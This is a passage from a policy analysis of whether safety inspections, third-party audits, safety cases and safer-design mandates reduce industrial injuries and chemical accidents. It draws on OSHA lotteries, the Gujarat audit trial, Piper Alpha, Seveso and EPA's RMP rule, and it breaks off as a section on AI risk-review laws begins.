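A thorough plan and an empty one can look alike on paper, so a mandate depends on a government inspector or private auditor visiting the site to check. Mendeloff and colleagues found that injuries fell after California inspectors cited specific failures. But inspectors tend to visit sites where things have recently gone badly, and those sites often improve anyway. The best studies avoid this problem by using inspections assigned by lottery or by an arbitrary cut-off.

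### Inspections by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen firms in high-injury industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The study detected no change in sales, employment or firm survival.

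The researchers did not have the full list from which the agency drew the names, so they built their own comparison group. Some firms in it may have been drawn but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review, which shares the study's title, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate. Reassuringly, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

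OSHA ran a larger lottery nationally. From 1999 it collected injury rates from tens of thousands of workplaces a year and sent its area offices a list of the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates. Many offices couldn't visit every workplace on their list, so OSHA's software picked some at random. Inspectors arrived unannounced, walked through the site looking for hazards and discussed any violations with the managers. OSHA issued citations for these, and usually fines, a few weeks later.

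Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces in OSHA's inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries involving days off work over four years, or 4% fewer after adjusting for chosen workplaces that OSHA never inspected. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard.

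*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same team, gives a larger estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the difference arises because OSHA eventually inspected many workplaces that the lottery had passed over. In the later paper's data, OSHA had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others by the fourth year. The lottery therefore changed whether OSHA visited at only about half of the workplaces, so an actual inspection should have about twice the effect that the raw comparison shows. Doubling the raw 3% gives 6%, and the longer follow-up and changes in method presumably account for the rest. The 9% figure is probably closer to the effect of an inspection, but the 4% figure is the one the researchers had committed to calculating in advance.

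### Inspections by cut-off

OSHA's list also created a natural experiment, because a workplace went on it if its injury rate passed a fixed cutoff. In one round the cutoff was 15 cases per 100 full-time workers, counting injuries that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer. Factories with rates of 14.9 and 15.1 were about equally dangerous, but only the second went on the list. Employers couldn't easily aim for a rate just under the cutoff, because they reported their injuries before OSHA set it.

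*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) uses 154,808 pairs of injury reports, each pair from the same workplace four years apart. Crossing the cutoff for planned inspections raised the chance of one by 22.7 percentage points and lowered the later injury rate by roughly 0.36 cases per 100 workers. If the extra inspections caused the whole drop, each one prevented about 1.6 cases per 100 workers (0.36 ÷ 0.227), a reduction of around 20%.

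The estimate rises to 2.2 cases when the researchers count only inspections that led to a citation, and to 2.5 for those that led to a penalty. Most of this increase comes from dividing the same drop in injuries among fewer workplaces, which assumes that inspections without a citation had no effect. The higher figures are therefore not strong evidence that the penalties themselves caused the drop.

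The total number of recorded injuries fell by much less, and that drop could have been due to chance. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections made some injuries milder, so that a worker who would have needed lighter duties needed only medical treatment. An employer could produce the same pattern by keeping injured workers on their normal jobs.

The US Department of Labor paid for its own evaluation of the program, and the result was less encouraging. In *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), neither a randomised trial nor a cut-off study found a statistically significant effect. Both were much smaller than the other studies of the federal program, and Li and Singleton got a similar null result when they used only the one year of data that the department's cut-off study used.

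| Study | Workplaces | Injuries counted | Effect of an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, California | 409 inspected, 409 matched | Compensation claims | 9.5% fewer |
| Arnold Ventures, federal lottery | 13,251 | Days off work | 4% fewer, just short of significance |
| Johnson and colleagues, same lottery | Similar sample, longer follow-up | Days off work | 9% fewer |
| Li and Singleton, federal cut-off | 154,808 pairs of reports | Days off, restricted duties or transfer | About 20% fewer near the cut-off |
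| US Department of Labor, trial and cut-off | 2,520 and 7,045 | Days off, restricted duties or transfer | No significant effect |

Together, these studies make it likely that inspecting a workplace reduces injuries there, probably by around a tenth. The 20% figure applies only to workplaces near the cut-off, which already had unusually high injury rates.

Johnson and colleagues found that uninspected workplaces just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries the next year than workplaces just below it. But OSHA did not tell employers that they were on the list until the inspector arrived, so they had little reason to react. A firm that knows an inspector is coming might behave differently. Li and Singleton also examined a lower cut-off, above which OSHA notified employers by letter that their injury rate was high. The letters did not measurably improve safety either.

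### Would the same hold for explosions?

These studies counted injuries that employers routinely record, not explosions or toxic releases, and Elliott and colleagues found no significant link between such injuries and chemical accidents. The inspections also looked for easily visible problems, such as missing machine guards, whereas an inspector needs time and training to see that a hazard analysis has overlooked a way for a tank to overfill.

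EPA could test directly whether inspections reduce accidents by choosing chemical plants for inspection by lottery, but the trial would have to be very large. Registered facilities had 0.70 reportable accidents per 100 facilities in 2023. Suppose EPA inspected a random half of a group of facilities and followed all of them for five years. If an inspection cut accidents by 9%, EPA would need about 40,000 facilities in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided 5% test, but only 11,510 are registered. If an inspection cut accidents by a quarter, about 5,000 in each half would be enough. That is feasible in principle, but it would require 5,000 inspections and include nearly every registered facility.

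### Do inspections need penalties?

Reviews of the wider research agree that inspections help, but they disagree about how much. Cochrane's *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a 2013 review of 23 studies, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but probably not in the short term. The reductions ranged from 3% to 23%. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence low or very low, and no study measured chemical exposure. Workers in some studies supported enforcement but doubted that it worked, because inspectors rarely came and employers could fix a violation only for the day of the visit.

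The newest review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), pooled 12 studies and found a larger average effect, a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The results varied so much between studies that the average means little, and most of the studies did not use random assignment. The two studies published since the previous review, one of them by Johnson and colleagues, gave a reduction of 11%, in line with the lotteries.

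*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covers 43 studies and gives the fullest account of the effect of penalties. The Canadian institute that produced it, the Institute for Work & Health, summarized the findings in *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015). The summary reports strong evidence that inspections ending in a citation or penalty reduce injuries. It reports moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect, and that the chance of an inspection has less effect than an actual inspection.

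Comparing inspections that end in penalties with those that don't may exaggerate the effect of penalties. Inspectors penalise workplaces where they find something wrong, and those workplaces have something to fix. A well-run factory gets no fine and has nothing to change, whether or not fines work. Schubert and colleagues similarly point out that an order or fine may be needed only where an employer ignores the inspector's letter. They also cite an American study in which deaths were lower where inspections and advisory visits were more common, but not where average penalties were higher.

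Tompa's team also found moderate evidence that new safety laws and regulations had no effect on injuries. This counts against planning mandates, but Tompa cautioned against concluding that new laws are useless. The places studied already had strong safety laws, so the new ones added little, and some researchers may have looked for effects too soon.

Rules that require a document can give employers little incentive to comply, as in California. The fine for having no written safety program was $150, according to the Insurance Journal (2012). State inspectors reached just over 1% of workplaces a year. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the expected penalty for not planning was therefore about $2 a year.

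### Why pipeline inspections seemed to achieve nothing

The main study of how enforcement affects industrial accidents, rather than injuries, is less favourable. *Will Additional Federal Enforcement Improve the Performance of Pipelines in the U.S.?* (Stafford, 2013) examined the 344 American companies that operate at least 100 miles of pipeline. It compared their accidents in 2009 and 2010 with the enforcement they faced from 2006 to 2008, allowing for their earlier accident records, the length of their networks and what they carried.

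She found no compelling evidence that federal inspections or fines improved performance. Companies that had faced larger proposed federal fines later had more incidents, about 1.3 for each extra $1 million. The exception among federal measures was the number of enforcement cases, since companies that had faced more cases later had fewer injuries and lost less oil, but not fewer incidents overall. State inspections were associated with fewer incidents.

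Several things could reconcile this with the lotteries, but the most important is probably that regulators focus on the companies they are worried about. Stafford found that federal inspectors went more often to companies that had recently had deaths. If dangerous companies attract more inspections and stay dangerous, inspections will look useless even when they help. Stafford reduced this problem by comparing past enforcement with later accidents, but she couldn't remove it without something like a lottery.

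The outcomes are also rare. In 2010, 69% of the companies reported no incidents and 99% had no deaths. One company reported $601 million of property damage, more than half the total for all 344, so a single disaster could greatly change the results for damage. Stafford also had data only on whole companies, some with thousands of miles of pipe. If an inspection improved one stretch, the effect would be hard to see in the company's total.

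Penalties were small compared with the harm. The federal regulator could fine a company at most $1 million for a series of violations, and it assessed just over $4.5 million in fines in 2010, when pipeline accidents caused almost $1.4 billion in property damage. But economists have long argued that OSHA's fines are too low too, yet its inspections seem to have reduced injuries, so small fines alone don't explain the difference.

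The inspector's power to order changes may matter more. An enforcement case can end in an order to replace a section of pipe or control corrosion, whereas an inspection that finds nothing wrong with the company's procedures leaves the pipe as it was. This would explain why cases were associated with less harm and inspections were not. It also fits Mendeloff and colleagues' finding that injuries fell after citations for specific failures, and Schubert and colleagues' finding that inspections with orders had a larger effect than inspections without them. The evidence from pipelines is still thin, since more cases were not associated with fewer incidents.

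After a gas explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010, Congress raised the maximum fines and paid for more inspectors. Until then, fewer than 120 federal inspectors and about 300 state inspectors had covered more than 2.5 million miles of pipeline, or about 6,000 miles per inspector.

### Who visits a chemical plant?

EPA's consultants estimated in 2013 that inspectors visited about 5% of RMP facilities a year. At that rate, an average facility would file four or five plans between visits.

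An inspector who visits can see far more than the filed plan contains. EPA's inspectors read the hazard analysis, check maintenance and training records, interview operators and walk through the plant. At the waterworks, an inspector could ask when somebody last tested the shut-off valve, look for the record and have an operator close the valve. The inspector could then tell whether the company had installed the safeguard and kept it working. Checking whether the hazard analysis missed something is harder, because the inspector has to know the process well enough to think of what the company's own team did not.

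*EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program for Airborne Chemical Releases* (2009), a report by the agency's inspector general, found that EPA had not inspected or audited 296 of the 493 facilities it classed as high-risk. Among facilities EPA had not visited, the high-risk ones were more than five times as likely to have had an accident as the others, so EPA could evidently tell which sites were more dangerous.

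Better targeting could make up for some of the shortage of inspectors. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where they were likely to do the most good. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. EPA could start with the 662 refineries and chemical plants that the 2024 rule singled out, which have a far higher accident rate than other facilities. If inspectors visited 5% of the register a year, or about 575 facilities, they could reach each of the 662 roughly every 14 months, but only by visiting nobody else. The other facilities had 73% of the accidents with off-site consequences between 2014 and 2023, and they would get no benefit if firms improve only when an inspector turns up, as OSHA's lists suggest.

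OSHA inspects many of the same plants under the PSM standard, but it has few inspectors. It inspects under 1% of workplaces each year, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). Schubert and colleagues report that the current administration has closed some OSHA offices.

### Auditors who work for the plant

Private auditors could reach more sites without more public money. The RMP rule already requires a compliance audit every three years, but one of the company's own employees can do it. An outsider should be more independent, though an outsider chosen and paid by the company may not be hired again after finding too many problems.

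The best test of this problem took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

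*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken the measurements. Independent engineers measured pollution at the same plants and found that 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

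Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
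- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new system. So the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

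Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Accurate audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

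The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. They estimate that doing the work properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per audit and paid only about 21,000 more. Without checks, an auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent numbers.

Safety audits are harder to check than pollution readings because two competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a hazard analysis is good enough, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get nearly the same number. A regulator could still send a second team to some plants to look for serious faults the first team missed. The Gujarat trial also lasted only two years, and with more time plants and auditors might have found ways around the new system.

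### An outside audit after an accident

From May 2027, EPA's 2024 rule would require a third-party audit after any reportable accident. The auditor could not profit from the outcome beyond the fee, and could not take a job with the company for two years afterwards. The company would have 90 days to say how it will respond to each finding. But the company would also choose and pay the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the trial.

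| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | EPA's 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The company |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody as a matter of routine |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Up to 50% more pay, in the second year | None |

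American audits may not be as unreliable. An American auditor who signs a false report risks a lawsuit if the plant later explodes, so auditors there may fabricate results less often. But they have the same conflict of interest, and certification under Responsible Care, which also relied on outside auditors, had no detectable effect on accidents.

In 2026, EPA proposed dropping or cutting back the requirement for an outside audit after an accident. The argument for keeping it is that an accident suggests the company's own audits missed something, so someone else should do the next one. The rule would also affect few firms, since about 80 accidents a year would lead to an audit at the 2023 rate.

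The argument for dropping it is that nobody has shown it would prevent accidents, and EPA can already order extra measures at a particular plant after an inspection. An outsider may also know the process less well than the company's engineers. An advantage of case-by-case orders is that a regulator first decides what is wrong, as in the enforcement cases that Stafford linked to less harm. But these orders depend on inspectors reaching the plant.

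EPA could require an audit only after a facility's second accident within five years, as its 2022 draft generally proposed. Of the 1,517 accidents between 2004 and 2013, 1,008 were a facility's first in that period, so this would remove at least two-thirds of the audits. It would still reach the worst performers, since the few facilities with repeat accidents had nearly half the total. But the audit would come too late to prevent the second accident, and a single accident can be a disaster.

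EPA could also keep the requirement and change who hires the auditor. Companies could pay into a fund, and EPA could assign auditors from an approved list. If it then sent its own inspectors to recheck a fifth of the plants, as in Gujarat, they would make about 16 visits a year.

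## Do rules that demand approval or safer design work better than rules that demand a plan?

A company covered by the RMP rule can file its plan and keep operating. Under some other regimes, the regulator can stop a firm from operating until it has accepted the firm's safety arrangements, and a few rules make the firm remove part of the hazard. Both approaches should prevent more accidents than a requirement to plan. Their accident records are mostly favourable, but too limited to show how much the rules contributed.

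### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines that carried gas from neighbouring platforms, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, a judge, reported on the Piper Alpha disaster in 1990. The platform had a permit system that should have told the night shift about the missing valve, but staff did not follow it properly. Cullen thought government inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test its safety. He recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over regulation from the energy ministry.

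Under regulations made in 1992, an operator must submit a safety case showing HSE that it has identified everything that could cause a major accident, that it controls those risks, that its management system works, and that the crew have a refuge where they could survive a fire until they escape. Since the end of November 1995, no platform has been allowed to operate in British waters without a safety case that HSE has accepted. Acceptance means that HSE is satisfied with the operator's approach, but it does not guarantee that the platform is safe. Operators at first had to resubmit the case every three years, but since 2005 they have instead had to review it thoroughly at least every five.

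In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, requiring approval greatly raises the expected penalty for not planning. A Californian employer without a written safety program faced an expected penalty of about $2 a year, while an operator without an accepted safety case loses the platform's whole output. Approval also gives the regulator a chance to catch a missed hazard or a weak safeguard before anyone is put at risk. It does much less to ensure that the company installs the safeguard and keeps it working, which still takes inspectors. The value of approval also depends on how carefully reviewers read the safety case, as the Nimrod safety case showed.

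No accident on a British platform since Piper Alpha has come close to its death toll, but this is weak evidence that the regime prevents such disasters. Britain's offshore industry was about 23 years old when Piper Alpha burned. If disasters of that size had kept happening once every 23 years on average, Britain would have had about a 26% chance of seeing none in the 31 years since the regime took full effect, when about 1.3 would be expected. The 23-year rate is also a guess from a single event.

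Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure because they are far more common and every fire on the scale of Piper Alpha starts with one. HSE has kept a database of them since October 1992, as Cullen recommended, and reported leaks have fallen a good deal since the 1990s. But the database and the regime began together, so there are no earlier figures to compare with. British oil production also peaked in 1999 and had dropped by about two-thirds by the mid-2010s, which alone would reduce the number of leaks. In 2010, when the regime was nearly 20 years old, the industry began its own campaign to halve leaks.

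After the deaths on Piper Alpha, the government also ordered a more specific remedy. In 1989, before any safety case existed, it required operators to fit emergency valves on the pipelines that lead to platforms. Such a valve might have cut off the fire's fuel. Part of any improvement since then is therefore due to a traditional rule that required every operator to install specific equipment.

The European Union adopted a similar approval system in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Its incident counts vary too much to show a trend. Agence Europe's *European Commission records increase in incidents at offshore oil and gas installations* reports 37 incidents in EU waters in 2022, up from 26 in 2021. About three-quarters of the 2022 incidents were unintended releases of oil or gas. A rise of that size could easily be chance. It may also reflect more inspections leading to more reports,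 since national authorities carried out 485 inspections in 2022, almost twice as many as the year before.

### Choosing between detailed rules and broad ones

American offshore regulation had the opposite history. Until 2010 it consisted largely of narrow technical requirements, and many observers thought it worked well. After Deepwater Horizon, critics blamed it for a "compliance mind-set" in which operators worked through a checklist and ignored risks that weren't on it. The government then required every operator to run a safety and environmental management system but, unlike Britain, did not require regulators to accept the system before work began.

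A committee of the US National Academies asked which approach regulators should choose, in the Transportation Research Board's 2018 report. It studied pipelines and offshore oil and gas in four countries, and it sorted rules by two questions. Does the rule deal with one contributor to risk, or with the risk as a whole? And does it specify what the firm must do, or what the firm must achieve? Applied to the waterworks and its chlorine, the answers give four kinds of rule:

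| | What the firm must do | What the firm must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **One contributor to risk** | Fit a particular shut-off valve | Stop any leak from the feed line within a set time |
| **The risk as a whole** | Analyse the hazards and run a safety program | Cause no harmful release, or pay for the damage |

Management-based regulation belongs in the bottom left corner. The committee thought it well suited to rare catastrophes, whose causes often differ from site to site, but only if the regulator can enforce the rule and judge the results, and the firms can do the analysis. Where either ability is missing and can't be developed, the regulator should expect poor results. FDA's seafood inspectors and many of the small firms they visited would not have met these conditions.

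The committee did not declare one kind of rule better. It found that claims about their advantages are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking. It wrote that management-based rules for rare disasters should make failures less likely "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically". It recommended combining types of rule, as the countries it studied do, and working with industry to track near misses and other warning signs. Britain did both after Piper Alpha by requiring valves on pipelines and keeping a database of leaks.

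This advice is sensible, but it gives a regulator little guidance when the choice is expensive. A safety case regime needs staff who can read hundreds of long technical documents and argue with the engineers who wrote them. Britain had at most a few hundred platforms to cover, while EPA has more than 11,000 facilities.

### Europe's Seveso directives

The European Union has tried something between requiring a plan and requiring approval, on a comparable scale. Its Seveso rules are named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The first directive dates from 1982, the second (Seveso II) from 1996 and the current one (Seveso III) from 2012. The rules divide sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances present. Upper-tier sites must write a safety report that includes a risk assessment, and the national authority must examine it and tell the operator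 its conclusions. The authority must also shut down any site whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

Seveso III also requires inspections every year at upper-tier sites and every three years at lower-tier sites, unless the authority sets its own programme after a systematic review of the hazards. The European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), the latest official evaluation, covers 11,059 sites in 2022. Between 2019 and 2022, inspectors visited 65% of upper-tier sites every year and 86% of lower-tier sites at least once in three years. That works out to more than 40% of all sites a year, compared with about 5% for EPA. Nine countries used their power to shut sites down, closing 67.

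Compliance was less complete in earlier years. The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) covers Seveso II, which set no inspection interval for lower-tier sites. Inspectors visited 65% of upper-tier sites at least once between 2009 and 2011, and 86% between 2012 and 2014. Public authorities had to write an emergency plan for the area around each upper-tier site and test it every three years, but by 2014 they had tested only three-quarters of the plans. One country had a single plan for all its sites and produced individual plans only after 2014.

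Accidents did not clearly decline under Seveso II. Countries reported 421 major accidents between 2000 and 2014, and the Commission called the yearly number "relatively stable". The number of upper-tier sites grew by about half between 2002 and 2014, so a steady count implies about a third fewer accidents per site. However, much of that growth came from countries joining the EU, which may have reported accidents differently from older members. Fewer people died over time, and countries reported no deaths outside a site after 2004.

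The 2025 evaluation is more confident, calling its data "evidence" that Seveso III contributes significantly to keeping major accidents rare. It reports that they fell to 22 a year in 2019–2022, from an average of fewer than 30 a year over a longer period. The European Commission's public summary, *Seveso report European industrial safety improved* (2025), repeats the figure of 22. That figure appears to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing all 87 published reports by four years, and 25 of those reports were of near misses or other events.

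| | 2000–2014 | 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 490 | 87 |
| Reports a year | 33 | 22 |
| Major accidents | 421 | 62 |
| Major accidents a year | 28 | 15.5 |

When major accidents are counted properly, the fall is larger than the Commission claims, but some of it will disappear as more accidents are reported. The database has only six for 2022, against 16, 16 and 24 in the three years before. Countries can take up to two years to report an accident, and the database leaves out those still under investigation. Without 2022, the average is about 19 a year, a third below the earlier level. Britain, which had 8% of the sites, also left the EU, and the pandemic disrupted industry in 2020. Allowing for both, the real decline is probably around a quarter.

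The evaluation's casualty figures are also unreliable. Its text gives 40 deaths and 155 injuries for the four years, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24 deaths and 96 injuries.

Even a real decline would not show that the directive caused it, since every large chemical site in the EU has been under some version of the rules for decades. The Commission warned in 2017 that accident counts mean little by themselves and that there were too few comparable accidents to draw sound conclusions. Between 2012 and 2014, 12 of the 18 member countries that had to inspect upper-tier sites every year inspected all or nearly all of them, while the others fell well short. Comparing accident trends in these two groups would be a fairer test of inspection than the EU total, though with 28 accidents a year spread over 28 countries, it might not detect much.

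Without such a test, the case for Seveso rests partly on the opinions of people who work under it. Salvi, Jovanovic and colleagues (2008), in *Study of the effectiveness of the Seveso II Directive*, collected 156 questionnaires for the Commission, 102 of them from industry. Companies, regulators and other groups all thought that Seveso sites had become recognisably safer than sites outside the directive, and nobody identified a provision as unnecessary. The companies' view is some evidence in the directive's favour, since they bear the cost. But 68% of the operators who replied belonged to multinationals, which tend to have their own safety standards, and companies said that they would have to meet the requirements anyway, so they may have been describing what good firms do with or without a directive.

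### Safer design in California

A safety case or a Seveso report can conclude that a dangerous process is well guarded. Some American rules require plants to consider first whether the danger is necessary. New Jersey has such a rule, but the results are too sparse to interpret. Contra Costa County, a refinery area on San Francisco Bay, has had one since 1999. Plants there must consider inherently safer designs, and county staff audit them every three years. The city of Richmond has a similar ordinance.

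Accidents fell after the county's ordinance took effect, but the two ordinances cover only eight plants. At the accident rate of the 662 refineries and chemical plants in EPA's 2024 rule, those eight would have about four accidents in ten years, and a rule that halved the rate would have only about a 12% chance of producing a statistically clear result. Refineries that use hydrogen fluoride had accidents much more often, about 1.4 each between 2014 and 2023. If the eight plants had accidents at that rate, the rule's chance of producing a clear result would be around half.

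The most serious accident in the area is evidence against the weaker form of such a rule. Chevron's Richmond refinery was subject to the city's ordinance when a corroded pipe ruptured there in 2012. The ordinance required the company to consider safer options but let it reject them, and its own specialists had been recommending a better pipe material for years. In 2017 California adopted a stricter rule for all its refineries. They must now look first for a way to remove a hazard, then for safeguards that work without power or people, then for alarms and procedures, and they must choose the most effective feasible option. The state has only about 15 refineries, so it will take a long time to tell from accident counts whether the rule works.

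### The safer-technology requirement of 2024

EPA's 2024 rule would have applied the same idea nationally. It has three parts, and the cost of each shows where the real demand lies:

| What the firm must do | Who must do it | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Look for safer technologies and alternatives | All refineries and chemical plants with Program 3 processes | $18.5 million |
| Assess whether inherently safer options are practicable | 662 of them | $27.0 million |
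| Put at least one measure in place | The same 662 | $168.7 million |

The 662 are plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in alkylation, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. Each would have to install a passive measure, such as a blast wall, adopt an inherently safer design, or combine alarms, automatic controls and procedures that reduced the risk as much.

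EPA's February 2026 proposal would withdraw everything except the search for safer options, which it would require only for new processes. Its main argument is a break-even calculation. Accidents at these plants cost an average of $277.6 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The installed measures would cost $168.7 million a year, so they would have to prevent about 60% of accident costs to break even. Adding the cost of the search and the assessment at the same plants raises the total to $208.9 million and the break-even share to 75%. EPA knows of no data suggesting that the measures would prevent even half.

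Evidence from other rules doesn't suggest that the 2024 requirement would prevent enough damage to cover its cost. EPA expected the original RMP rule to prevent 25% of the damage from accidents, and inspections seem to prevent about a tenth of ordinary injuries. If the 2024 requirement prevented 25%, it would save about $69 million a year, which is $140 million less than its cost.

But the $277.6 million covers only accidents in those ten years, when no toxic cloud reached a crowded neighbourhood and killed hundreds of people, and EPA acknowledges that it leaves out some kinds of harm. To make up the missing $140 million a year, the requirement would have to prevent one $14 billion disaster every century. Bhopal killed more than 2,000 people, which would exceed that figure at $7 million a death. The economic case depends on whether American plants face a one-in-a-century risk of another Bhopal,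 which can't be determined from the accident record.

EPA is right that a change can move a risk instead of removing it, since a new chemical or redesigned process brings hazards that nobody at the plant has met before. It is also plausible, as EPA argues, that firms will look less hard for safer options if they must install whatever proves practicable. Replacing a refinery's hydrogen fluoride unit can cost between $50 million and $900 million, so a company that expects to have to pay has an incentive to conclude that the replacement isn't practicable. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same problem in firms that prefer not to find hazards that are expensive to fix.

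EPA's argument about neighbouring plants is weaker. The agency dismisses the one-mile criterion because it knows of no release at one plant that set off another next door. But people living between two plants face the risk from both, even if a release at one could not set off another. EPA does not dispute that people living near clusters of refineries and chemical plants have had more accidents and more harm from them.

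EPA prefers to deal with dangerous plants one at a time, through inspections and enforcement. By its figures, six of the 43 refineries with hydrogen fluoride units account for about 44% of accident costs at all 662 plants, so acting on those six could have prevented nearly half of those costs. However, EPA would have had to identify them in advance. It says that a past accident is among the best predictors of another, but choosing plants that way cannot prevent a catastrophe at a plant that has had no earlier accident.

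The requirement EPA would keep is also hard to reconcile with its reasoning. EPA calls the assessment of safer options a paperwork burden that would bring no safety benefit unless the firm acts on it, yet it would make firms evaluate safer options for new processes with no duty to adopt any. The better defence is that a company that has not yet built a process can choose a safer design cheaply, whereas one with a working plant would have to rebuild. EPA would also start collecting data on which safer designs firms consider and why they reject them, which would make it possible to judge the next version of the rule. It also asked for comments on an intermediate option that would keep the duty to install something at plants with "heightened risk", such as those that had failed to report accidents or had several serious violations.

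Opponents of the proposal object to having to prove that the 2024 rule should stay. In Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, a staff member describes a meeting at which EPA officials repeatedly asked for that proof, although the agency had already made the case itself. Critics also point to a recent rise in accidents. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that chemical releases that hurt or killed people rose by nearly 50%. If that figure comes from the Chemical Safety Board's count, it includes many sites outside the RMP rule. EPA had not issued a final rule by early December 2026.

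### Firms that got rid of the chemical

The RMP rule may have led some firms to choose safer designs without requiring them to. It applies only to facilities that hold more than a threshold quantity of a hazardous chemical, so a firm can avoid it by holding less. Kleindorfer and colleagues attributed much of the fall in registered facilities after the first filing to firms that cut their holdings or switched chemicals. If they are right, the threshold may have prevented more harm than the plans did.

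But a site can leave the register in several ways, and some of them do little for the neighbours. The imaginary waterworks with two one-ton cylinders, 4,000 pounds against a threshold of 2,500, has these choices:

| How it leaves the register | What happens to the hazard |
|---|---|
| Switches to bleach | The cylinders are gone. Bleach can still give off chlorine if someone mixes it with acid, but in smaller amounts |
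| Keeps one cylinder and orders the next when it runs low | The worst case is unchanged, because it already assumed that only one cylinder empties |
| Moves the second cylinder to a distant building | The same amount of chlorine is on site, but one accident is less likely to release both |
| Finds that it had overestimated its stock | Nothing changes |
| Closes, and the town buys water from elsewhere | The hazard disappears here and may grow at the other works |

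EPA's register would show the same result in all five cases, which is one reason the size of the safety gain is hard to estimate.

Facilities also had reasons other than the rule to switch. Washington's main sewage plant, Blue Plains, gave up chlorine gas in the months after the attacks of September 2001 because its managers feared that terrorists would target the tanks. Other plants may have switched for the same reason between the two filings. The filing counts are also hard to interpret because Congress exempted many sites that hold fuels such as propane in 1999. That probably helps explain why fewer than a quarter of the facilities EPA expected to file plans did so. The shortfall might otherwise suggest that many facilities had given up dangerous chemicals.

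The incentive also weakens as the hazard grows. A waterworks slightly over the threshold can get below it by changing its deliveries, but a refinery with a hundred times the threshold quantity can't. The facilities that filed both times held more dangerous material the second time. The threshold therefore probably did the most good at small sites, some in the middle of towns, leaving plans and inspections to control the risk from the largest stocks.

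## What do periodic AI risk reviews require, and what have checks of them found?

California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to write down how they manage their worst risks and to review that document at least once a year. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. These rules cover "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and are meant to prevent rare disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. As under the RMP rule, companies don't have to wait for a regulator to accept the document.

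### California and New York

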